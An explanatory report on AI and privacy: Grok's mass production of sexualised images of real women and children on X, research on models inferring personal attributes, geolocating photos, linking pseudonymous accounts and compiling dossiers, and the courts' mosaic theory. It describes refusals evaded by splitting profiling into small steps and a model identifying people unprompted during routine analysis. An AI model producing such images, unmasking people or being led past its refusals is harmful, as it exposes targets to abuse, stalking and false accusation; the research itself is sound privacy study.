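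The largest known case of people using a chatbot to sexualise photographs of others happened on the social media platform X in late December 2025. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a new feature let users alter pictures on the platform with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok's account would post the altered version in public. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked for sexualised pictures of children.

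On 31 December, Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the detailed results. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify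 another 20,000 and checked 100 of them by eye. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

| Source of the estimate | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
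| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 an hour |

These estimates agree reasonably well. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, while the *Times* total averages 200,000 and the Center's about 270,000. They differ partly because the *Times* counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure, while the Center included men and children and counted swimwear and underwear as revealing. None of the totals is a count of nude pictures, or of pictures that the person shown had objected to. Some users may have been editing photographs of themselves, although Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok, for any purpose, came from someone other than the author of the original post.

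The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age or content would widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but the estimate could be too high or too low. Bouchaud's sample was the same size, but the period it covered overlapped with the Center's by only a few days. Among its images of people who looked 18 or younger, a manual check found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

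### What made Grok's pictures possible

Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a public figure whom the Google model recognised. Most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, who were far less famous than someone had to be for Verma's models to draw them from a name. Grok's model took their faces from the photographs in their own posts, and the people requesting the images did not have to fine-tune anything. The model had learned to draw bodies and clothes in its original training, and it could combine them with any face.

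xAI's training data may still have mattered, since a model that had seen no sexual imagery would probably have been worse at producing it. Vergnolle mentions an accusation, so far unproven, that the data included child abuse material, but the model could have produced the images without such material by combining concepts it had learned separately.

The timing suggests that the changes in output had more to do with the product than with the model. Output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post. On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Grok's own website and app had looser limits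 and continued to produce far more explicit pictures. xAI may have changed the model at the same time, but the restrictions on access and requests are enough to explain most of the drop. Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

An investigation found explicit images still on the platform after the restrictions, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June. The European Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

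### Who appears in the pictures now

Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. Software classified 55.8% of them (60% of the videos and 53% of the images) as showing people who were not celebrities. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counted as a celebrity.

Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift from public figures towards people whom users know. The real change is probably smaller, because a major site in the earlier research accepted only celebrities as subjects, while this forum accepted anyone. The classifier was also 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. Even if it was wrong equally often on the full collection, and every error mislabelled a celebrity as a private person, about 44% of the items would still show people who were not celebrities.

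## How well can language models build a dossier from public traces?

A dossier on Carol would draw only on things that she and other people have already published, so compiling one takes searching and reading but no fakery. A language model could help in three ways. It could infer something Carol hasn't stated, such as her age, from what mossyboots writes. It could work out that two bodies of text, such as the forum posts and the podcast page, concern the same person. Or it could start from her name and search the web for everything about her. A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at another. For example, it may correctly guess that mossyboots is a teacher in her forties but still fail to find her name.

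### Inferring attributes from text

In the best-known early test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, such as age, income and location. They then gave the users' comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%).

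In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. Deleting place names doesn't remove clues like this. After a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

The researchers assigned the labels using their own judgement, and the Reddit users never confirmed them, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers. Those readers were confident about only 1,066 attributes across the 520 profiles, or about two of the eight per person, so the typical profile revealed less than the 85.5% figure suggests.

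People are poor at noticing what they give away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### Inferring a location from a photograph

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even without the location tag that phones attach. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes, and asked models for the address. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 564 metres, the limit California's privacy law uses for sensitive location data.

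With one guess, GPT-5 did this for 17.4% of the photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for 268 non-experts recruited online. When the two models gave an address, their median error was between 4 and 5 kilometres, compared with 37 kilometres for the humans. The models did worse on private homes than on portraits taken elsewhere.

A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers a square kilometre, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. Most of these answers would not be enough for a stalker to find someone's home, but they could help when combined with other facts, such as a forum poster's earlier mention of the part of town where she walks her dog.

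More recently, *Not Where You Think* (2026) reported that commercial reasoning models can also locate ordinary photographs with no metadata or famous landmarks. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), further training has significantly improved models' accuracy on street-view images, and providers such as OpenAI rely on their models to refuse such requests. Small models that anyone can download are less restrained. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four of them and found that 23% to 44% of their answers gave more detail than human annotators thought appropriate.

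### Linking two accounts

Suppose Carol's headteacher suspects that someone on the staff is complaining online and wants to find the account. Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of search by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site. They knew the correct matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News pages, and they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test.

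The system has three main stages. A language model condenses each person's posts into a summary of features such as job, city and hobbies. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and shortlists the most similar candidates. A stronger model then compares the shortlisted people with the target and either picks one, with a confidence score, or declines to answer.

The searcher can raise precision, the share of the system's identifications that are right, by accepting only matches with very high confidence scores. Doing so lowers recall, the share of all findable people whom the system correctly identifies.

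For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted a 2008 method that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review profiles. It scores two profiles by the attributes they share, giving rare attributes more weight. They also ran two tests in which they split each Reddit user's posts in half and tried to match the halves.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method's recall at 99% precision |
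|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit film reviews in different communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

The film test is the hardest because the system used only people's opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Each extra film rules out more candidates, much as Carol's job, age and whippet do. Matching gets somewhat harder as the pool grows. On the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

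Because the older method failed almost completely, language models look better by comparison than they would on tidier data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the original Netflix task with a pool of 1,000 users. When the searcher knew eight of a person's ratings, with some errors in the scores and dates, GPT-5 and the older method both found the right user about 99% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and the older method 56.0%, while Claude 4.5 did no better than the older method. Language models' main advantage is that they can work from ordinary writing, which is what most people leave online.

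### What this means for 10,000 accounts

Suppose someone runs the LinkedIn system on 10,000 people, all of whom have an account in the pool. At 54.2% recall and 90% precision, it links 5,420 people to the right account and about 600 to the wrong one, and gives no answer for the remaining 4,000 or so. At 99% precision, it makes 4,510 correct links and about 46 wrong ones, so the stricter setting loses 910 correct links and avoids more than 550 wrong ones.

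In real use, many targets won't have an account in the pool at all. The headteacher's suspect may never have posted anything. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

*π* is the share of targets who are in the pool, and *R* is recall. *W* is the share of targets in the pool whom the system links to the wrong account, and *F* is the share of absent targets whom it links to any account. The table uses an *R* of 54% and a *W* of 6%, which give 90% precision when everyone is in the pool. The 10% used for *F* is made up. It is higher than *W* because an absent target has no correct account for the system to choose instead of a wrong one.

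| Targets in the pool, out of 10,000 | Right links | Wrong links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,400 | 600 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 2,700 | 800 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 540 | 960 | 36% |
| 100 | 54 | 996 | 5% |

The system is equally good in every row, but in the last one 19 out of 20 links are wrong.

A searcher can limit wrong links by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. Their test is too small to establish this. Out of a million such targets, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong link among the other 999,900. The test had 5,000 targets without a match, too few to rule out an error rate of one in 5,000, which would produce about 200 wrong links for every nine right ones.

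### Putting a name to a text

Lermen and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify people without a prepared pool of candidates. They gave summaries of online profiles, again without direct identifiers, to an agent, which is a language model that can run web searches and decide what to look for next. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

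It did less well with Reddit users. Among 25 people who posted about academic life, it identified 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in software engineering, it identified nine correctly and one wrongly. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posts were less distinctive because many didn't mention an employer or project.

They then tested the agent on real interviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published partly redacted transcripts in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic had the scientists' names to check against.

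Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) avoided that problem by using synthetic interviews about real people. They chose 822 people who had invited questions on Reddit, usually about their work, and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model turned facts from each person's pages into an interview without names, and other models tried to identify the person. The best five set-ups included the right name among their suggestions for 47% to 48% of the interviews.

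Those set-ups often suggested several names, but their confidence ratings helped separate right guesses from wrong ones. For the six best-calibrated set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the model rated as high or very high confidence. A searcher could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them by hand.

Success depended heavily on occupation. Averaged across the set-ups, the models confidently identified 51% of professors and 6% of actors. Wen and Li argue that professors are easier to identify because their university, research topic and publications are all indexed online and together fit one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Carol's job is closer to the actors' in this respect, since thousands of people teach in secondary schools, although her whippet and gardening podcast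 would make her easier to identify.

Removing names from a text offers limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one model had previously solved, and at least one model still solved 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but made the interviews less useful to researchers.

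### How much comes from training and how much from search?

Wen and Li ran the same models with and without web search to separate what the models had learned about a person in training from what they found by searching. Without search, three models that anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) named 15% to 28% of the interviewees. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, training also seems to account for about half of the successes with search. In those cases, the model searched for the person's name before any result had mentioned it, apparently to check a guess. About 80% of these answers were still right without search, compared with only 25% and 18% for the two models when the name had first appeared in a search result.

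These figures would be much lower for someone like Carol. More than half of the people in the test were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. The models may also have been trained on their Reddit question sessions, which Wen and Li could keep out of the search results but not out of the training data.

Search matters far more for people with less of a public presence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked models about 30 computer scientists, giving only their names and institutions. Without web search, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 produced no correct facts. With search, 71% of GPT-4o's facts were correct. These models were older than Wen and Li's, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of public presence, but both found that search greatly extends what a model can find.

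In Wen and Li's test, models identified the target 91% of the time once the target's name had appeared in a search result. Finding a page with the name was harder, and even the best set-up did so for only 53% of the interviews. Removing one well-indexed page could therefore protect someone whom no model can identify without searching.

### Compiling a full profile

Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and institution, searches repeatedly, reads pages and pictures, and keeps a running list of facts. They tested it on the same 30 scientists, who had all agreed to take part, and compared it with human experts.

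| | Facts per person | Share correct | Source pages per person | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 12.8 | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 11.9 | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 13.9 | 14 |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 14.6 | 18 |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It listed six times as many facts as the experts, but from slightly fewer source pages. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from writing down every detail on a page, whereas a person would note the main points. The experts made no mistakes, while the Gemini version made about seven per profile and the GPT-4.1 version about 21.

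The errors were also uneven. Chen and colleagues sorted the facts into 17 categories, and in one of them 98% of Gemini's facts were correct, compared with only 21% of GPT-4.1's. A reader of the finished profile could not easily tell which parts to distrust.

Another test used 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. This is better evidence than the test on scientists because the volunteers knew the truth about their own lives. But they had all chosen to take part, and Chen and colleagues report that about half of the study's main participants were scholars, who tend to have a lot about them online.

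An agent can combine public posts to infer facts that no single post contains. It found that one volunteer posted from cafés near their workplace in one city and from another city at weekends, and also reviewed expensive restaurants. From this it inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all three.

Refusals did not reliably prevent profiling. Google's deep research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests about the scientists. The same model refused only 3% of the time in Chen and colleagues' agent, which divides the work into small steps that look like ordinary reading and summarising. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks blocked almost nothing. Wen and Li had more success with a similar instruction, which cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but the effect varied between models. GPT-5.6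 Terra, at its highest effort setting, stopped naming anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick still named someone in 139 of 143 cases.

### From test subjects to real targets

Researchers need to know the right answers to score these tests, which tends to select people who are easy to find. Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News users had published their own identities, and Wen and Li's subjects had invited strangers to ask about their lives. Someone who wants to stay anonymous would probably reveal less. Lermen and colleagues accept that their measured recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other people. Even if that is true, precision would fall when fewer targets can be found, as the table of 10,000 targets shows.

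Real interviews give a sense of how large the difference might be. Wen and Li searched for the people behind all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published. A first pass gave a confident answer for 124, but 60 of these pointed to the dataset instead of a person. After repeated runs, 43 interviews (3.4%) consistently led to the same individual. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar search that kept 53 interviews, including some that led to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

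That is far below the 47% to 48% in the synthetic interviews. Some of the gap comes from the strict checks and from using a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of the search. Current models might find more. But many of the interviewees had probably said too little, or had too little about them online, for anyone to identify them.

A lower success rate also raises the cost of each correct identification. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, or $1.50 to $6 for each Hacker News user it correctly named. If it correctly named only 3.4% of users, each correct name would cost roughly $30 to $120. That is still cheap for a stalker with one target, although the stalker would most likely get no answer. The cost is more of an obstacle to someone who wants to unmask a whole forum.

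Claims that models outperform human investigators also need care. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but they didn't time anyone. Staab and colleagues put the cost of inferring attributes with a model at a hundredth of the cost of using human labellers. Chen and colleagues' experts took about as long per person as the Gemini agent did. It is safer to conclude that models make this work cheap enough to repeat on many people, though a skilled investigator may still be more accurate on any one of them.

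None of these studies followed a profile through to a crime. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Fred Heiding and others, which Lermen and colleagues cite. AI agents compiled profiles from public information and used them to write personalised phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Recipients clicked the links about as often as they clicked those in emails written by human experts.

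Models can also cause harm when the user has no malicious intent. Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks involving anonymised records and a second source that contained names. Nobody asked for an identification, but Claude 4.5 still linked the right person in 16 of 20 constructed cases. Models can also harm someone other than the target. When the right name was in the search results but Wen and Li's models settled on someone else, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. If someone searching for mossyboots settled on another teacher with a whippet, that teacher would get the blame for Carol's complaints.

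## Does training itself join harmless facts into knowledge about a person?

Three of the models Wen and Li tested could name some interviewees without searching the web, so they had learned about those people in training. In many cases, that information may have come from a single page. A stronger claim is that training can combine pages into knowledge that no single document contains. In Carol's case, that would be the link between her podcast page and mossyboots's posts, which both mention a whippet called Biscuit.

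Experiments on out-of-context reasoning show that training can combine documents in this way. But they mostly involve famous places, simple arithmetic or broad political leanings, and it is much less clear that training does the same with facts about someone like Carol.

### A city with no name

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between named cities and five cities identified only by codes. The five were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no training example matched a code to its city's name. Paris was "City 50337", which one example placed 11,800 kilometres from Santiago and another placed north of Kinshasa.

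One distance places the city only somewhere on a large circle around Santiago. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third usually shows which point is right. The researchers made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance. They also used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the answer couldn't be inferred from a nearby city. Each code name appeared in 5,045 examples. Of these, 5,000 came from two questions about each of 500 reference cities, with each question worded five ways, and the other 45 came from comparisons among the five coded places.

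The researchers then asked which city each code stood for, with no distances in the prompt. Across ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. A model that knew the five cities but not which code matched which would score 20%. GPT-3.5 also chose a typical local food from five options about 57% of the time, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To do this, it had to link the code to a country and the country to its food, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing about food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

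The fine-tuned model probably made the connection during training, rather than recalling a few distances when it saw the question and working out the answer on the spot. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 relevant examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. It did no better than the baseline.

Another of their tasks shows that training can combine information from many documents. Each training example gave the result of one flip of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases by looking at the probabilities it gave for each answer, although the models' own answers were often wrong.

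### Where the city experiment failed

Even with thousands of examples per city, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong name 44% of the time. The researchers had chosen famous cities, which were easier for the model to recognise, because it tended to replace obscure places with famous ones. When they used Ankara, it answered "Istanbul", even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

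Every example also included an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities and that the model had access to a database of their names. A forum archive contains no similar hint that mossyboots is someone whose real name appears elsewhere in the data.

Treutlein and colleagues tested a case without code names, training the model on pairs of numbers produced by two unlabelled rules, such as "subtract one" and "multiply by three". The model picked out the two rules from a list more often than chance, but still did poorly. Carol's case is easier in this respect because all her posts share the label "mossyboots".

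The answer didn't always have to be famous, since fine-tuned models could also state rules such as "add 883", which had probably been rare in their earlier training. But the examples themselves contain everything needed to work out that rule. A model can't work out the name "Carol Whitby" from text about mossyboots's whippet, so it must have stored the name from somewhere else.

### Harmless examples that point to a type of person

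Later experiments looked at what a model learns about the source of its training examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then answered questions about other topics as if it were living in the 19th century.

The same line of work, which Betley and colleagues call weird generalisation, includes a December 2025 experiment with many biographical facts that are harmless individually but together point to one historical figure. This is closer to Carol's case because the facts describe a person. But a well-known historical figure appears many times in the data used to train a model before fine-tuning, so the model only has to match the facts to a biography it has already learned, which it can't do for Carol.

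Harmless-looking examples can also convey political views. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned left or right. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Data about musical taste, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect.

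These models had learned which opinions and tastes tend to go together, which is knowledge about types of people. It could help a model guess how mossyboots votes. To identify her, the model would also need details that fit only her, and it must have stored her name. The experiments also measured the models' own behavior after training, and a model can adopt a person's style or opinions without being able to identify that person.

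### Memories assembled from near-copies

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), from Imperial College London, uses "mosaic" for a different effect. It found that altered copies of a passage in the training data, as well as exact copies, contribute to a model memorising it. Developers had generally assumed that memorisation came from exact repetition.

The researchers wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). They chose at random, with even odds, whether to add each passage and several altered copies of it to the training data. They then trained four small language models further on this data and measured how reliably they could tell from the models' predictions which passages had been included. They repeated the test with exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a share of the effect of an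 exact one.

| Change to the copy | Effect, where an exact copy counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Whole passage paraphrased | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The second and fourth rows come from one of the four models. The fourth shows a range because three different language models wrote the paraphrases.

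Suppose ten podcast directories carry different versions of the description of Carol's episode, each with a tenth of the words changed. Together they would count as about six exact copies. Mireshghallah and Li saw little danger for text that appeared fewer than four times, so even a private person's details could pass that threshold without any exact repetition. Models also occasionally memorise a passage that appears only once in their training data. Some of these memories seem to disappear during training and come back later without the model being trained on the text again.

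The table also shows that shared wording matters more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 random replacements, which would often be nonsense, added more to the memory than a sensible paraphrase did. A full paraphrase contributed at most about a third as much as an exact copy. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Imperial's news article on the study, says that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, which is fair for light edits but not for full paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models trained from scratch might depend less on exact wording.

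The directories could therefore help a model memorise that Carol Whitby keeps a whippet called Biscuit, because they all repeat roughly the same sentence. A forum post about Biscuit eating a pile of marking shares few words with that sentence, so it would hardly strengthen the memory. A memorised description would contain only what all ten directories had already published. Identifying mossyboots would take a further step, since no version of the description mentions the forum.

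Memorisation still matters for that step, because a model can't connect two documents unless it has kept something from each. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale found GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had stored large portions of some of their training material.

### What models say about private people without searching

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) let 303 EU residents test what GPT-4o associated with their full names. Participants chose from 50 attributes and judged the answers themselves. The model's top guess was right 45% of the time, and for 11 attributes it was right at least 60% of the time.

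| Attribute | People who tested it | Top guess correct | Said it was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The model was most accurate on details that a stranger could guess from a name. Someone called Katarzyna Nowak is very likely a woman who speaks Polish. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for the others. The model also gave the right "number of people killed" for seven of the eight participants who asked, presumably because the answer for nearly everyone is zero.

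Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains everything, partly because accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32% for other details. But sex and native language are both easy to guess and often online, so they would produce some of this difference even if the model's training data contained nothing about these people. Occupation is a better test. Of the 30 people who asked about their job, 25 said it was online, but the model was right for only two. The method tended to cut answers to a single word, so it may have missed some job titles.

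The test also gave the model some help. Staufer and Morehouse had it complete sentences that ended in the first two letters of a possible answer. For each wording, they used the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random pairs of letters as decoys. "Her eye colour is bl" makes "blue" a likely completion for anyone. The researchers point out that accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, which guessing the most common colour wouldn't explain. The letters might still explain that accuracy. The researchers subtracted the model's answers about an unnamed "person", which should remove some of this help but perhaps not all of it.

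On a comparison set of 100 public figures, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced were right. The chance of guessing a full date correctly is less than one in 35,000, so the models must have stored these dates. GPT-4o was right for only two of the 44 private people who asked. That low accuracy fits Chen and colleagues' test on computer scientists, in which models without web search also failed.

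Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) list four possible sources of a correct answer in a companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*. The model may have memorised a record, inferred the answer from cues in the question, combined indirect clues from its training data, or relied on what is common in the population. They conclude that one can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened. Their audit therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o had joined any facts about the participants, and its low scores for jobs and birth dates suggest that it had little information about most of them.

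### Confident mistakes

More than half of GPT-4o's top guesses about private people were wrong. Some errors were default answers that it gave to almost anyone. Several models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked about handedness and "+1", the dialling code for North America, when asked for a phone number. Their measured confidence in these answers was high, especially for invented names. GPT-4o gave the right answer to one of the 17 participants who asked it about their handedness.

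Shared names cause another kind of error. A question about Carol Whitby could bring up facts about a different Carol Whitby, or about a better-known person with a similar name. Adding "the teacher" would narrow the question, but Staufer and colleagues warn that such context can also push the model towards stereotypes, so it might describe a typical teacher instead of her.

A wrong connection can be far more damaging than a wrong eye colour. Microsoft's Bing Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered. His name and the crimes appeared in the same articles, but the chatbot got the relationship between them wrong. Copilot could also search the web, so the case doesn't show how much of the error came from training. Other chatbots have falsely accused people of crimes and announced deaths that never happened.

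### How far is City 50337 from Carol?

The city experiment had 5,045 examples for each place, all on the same subject and in similar wording. Carol has one podcast page and perhaps a few dozen posts that mention Biscuit, among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues expected that such irrelevant material could make joining facts harder in pre-training, but that its greater variety might help. Their experiments all used fine-tuning, so they can't show which effect is stronger. If a company fine-tuned a model on the dog forum's archive, her posts would make up much more of the data, but the podcast page would still be a single document from pre-training.

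Carol's obscurity is probably the larger obstacle. GPT-3.5 had stored a great deal about Paris before it was given any distances, and it still confused Ankara with Istanbul. A model that had stored little about Carol might pick a better-known whippet owner instead, as Wen and Li's models often named a specific wrong person.

The order in which a fact is stated could also keep the model from making the connection. Treutlein and colleagues mention earlier work on the "reversal curse", in which models that learned a relationship in one direction could not use it in the other. The podcast page says that Carol Whitby keeps a whippet called Biscuit, but identifying mossyboots requires going from the whippet to its owner. The researchers suspect that their arithmetic tasks escaped this problem because the rules were simple and the model had already learned how to reverse them. The model has no general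 rule for working out who owns which dog.

Some of these obstacles may have shrunk. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 at joining facts, and current models are far more capable than either. They can also write out their reasoning before answering. A model that had memorised both pages could recall mossyboots's whippet, list the whippet owners whose names it had memorised and compare them with mossyboots. Training would then have supplied only the separate facts, but Carol would still be identified when the model joined them to answer a question.

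### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this without endangering anyone by adding invented people to a model's pre-training data. Suppose they made up 1,000 people, each with a named web page and a set of pseudonymous posts that shared two or three unusual details with it. They could randomly assign 250 people to each of four groups:

- both the page and the posts go into the training data
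- only the page goes in
- only the posts go in
- neither goes in

After training, the researchers would ask the model who was behind each account, without giving it a search tool. A model that guessed from general patterns would do about equally badly on all four groups. If the model named 25 of the 250 people in the first group and none of the other 750, it would have combined the two sources, because neither was enough alone. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning would help show whether the model combined them during training or when it was answering the question.

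The number of copies would matter as much as the success rate. People like Carol would be at risk if the model succeeded with one page and a few dozen posts, but if it needed thousands of documents per person, the risk would fall mainly on people who are already well known. The researchers would also need to vary the wording, since near-identical phrases could make the task easier than it would be with real forum posts.

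A test on real people would need volunteers who had pseudonymous accounts and agreed to let researchers try to identify them. It would also need a model whose training data researchers could search for any document that already revealed who owned the accounts. If they found none and the model still named the volunteers more often than it named similar people with no connection to the accounts, that would be strong evidence that training had joined separate facts. On a forum with 100,000 members, even a 1% success rate would expose about 1,000 people.

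## What is the mosaic theory, and what have courts done with it?

American courts have used the mosaic theory in two bodies of law. In secrecy cases, government agencies use it to justify withholding facts that look harmless. In privacy cases, individuals use it to argue that the police have learned too much about them, even if anyone could have seen each thing the police learned. The theory gives the government more power in secrecy cases and less in privacy cases, so a judge could reasonably accept one use and reject the other.

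### Keeping harmless facts secret

Judge Roger Robb gave the best-known early statement of the theory in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The NSA refused to say whether it had, and the plaintiffs argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

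Robb called this naive, because a foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the NSA's answers. Suppose an embassy had sent telegrams to ten activists, six over one cable and four over another. If the NSA admitted having the six and denied having the four, the embassy would know which cable to avoid. Robb wrote that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work.

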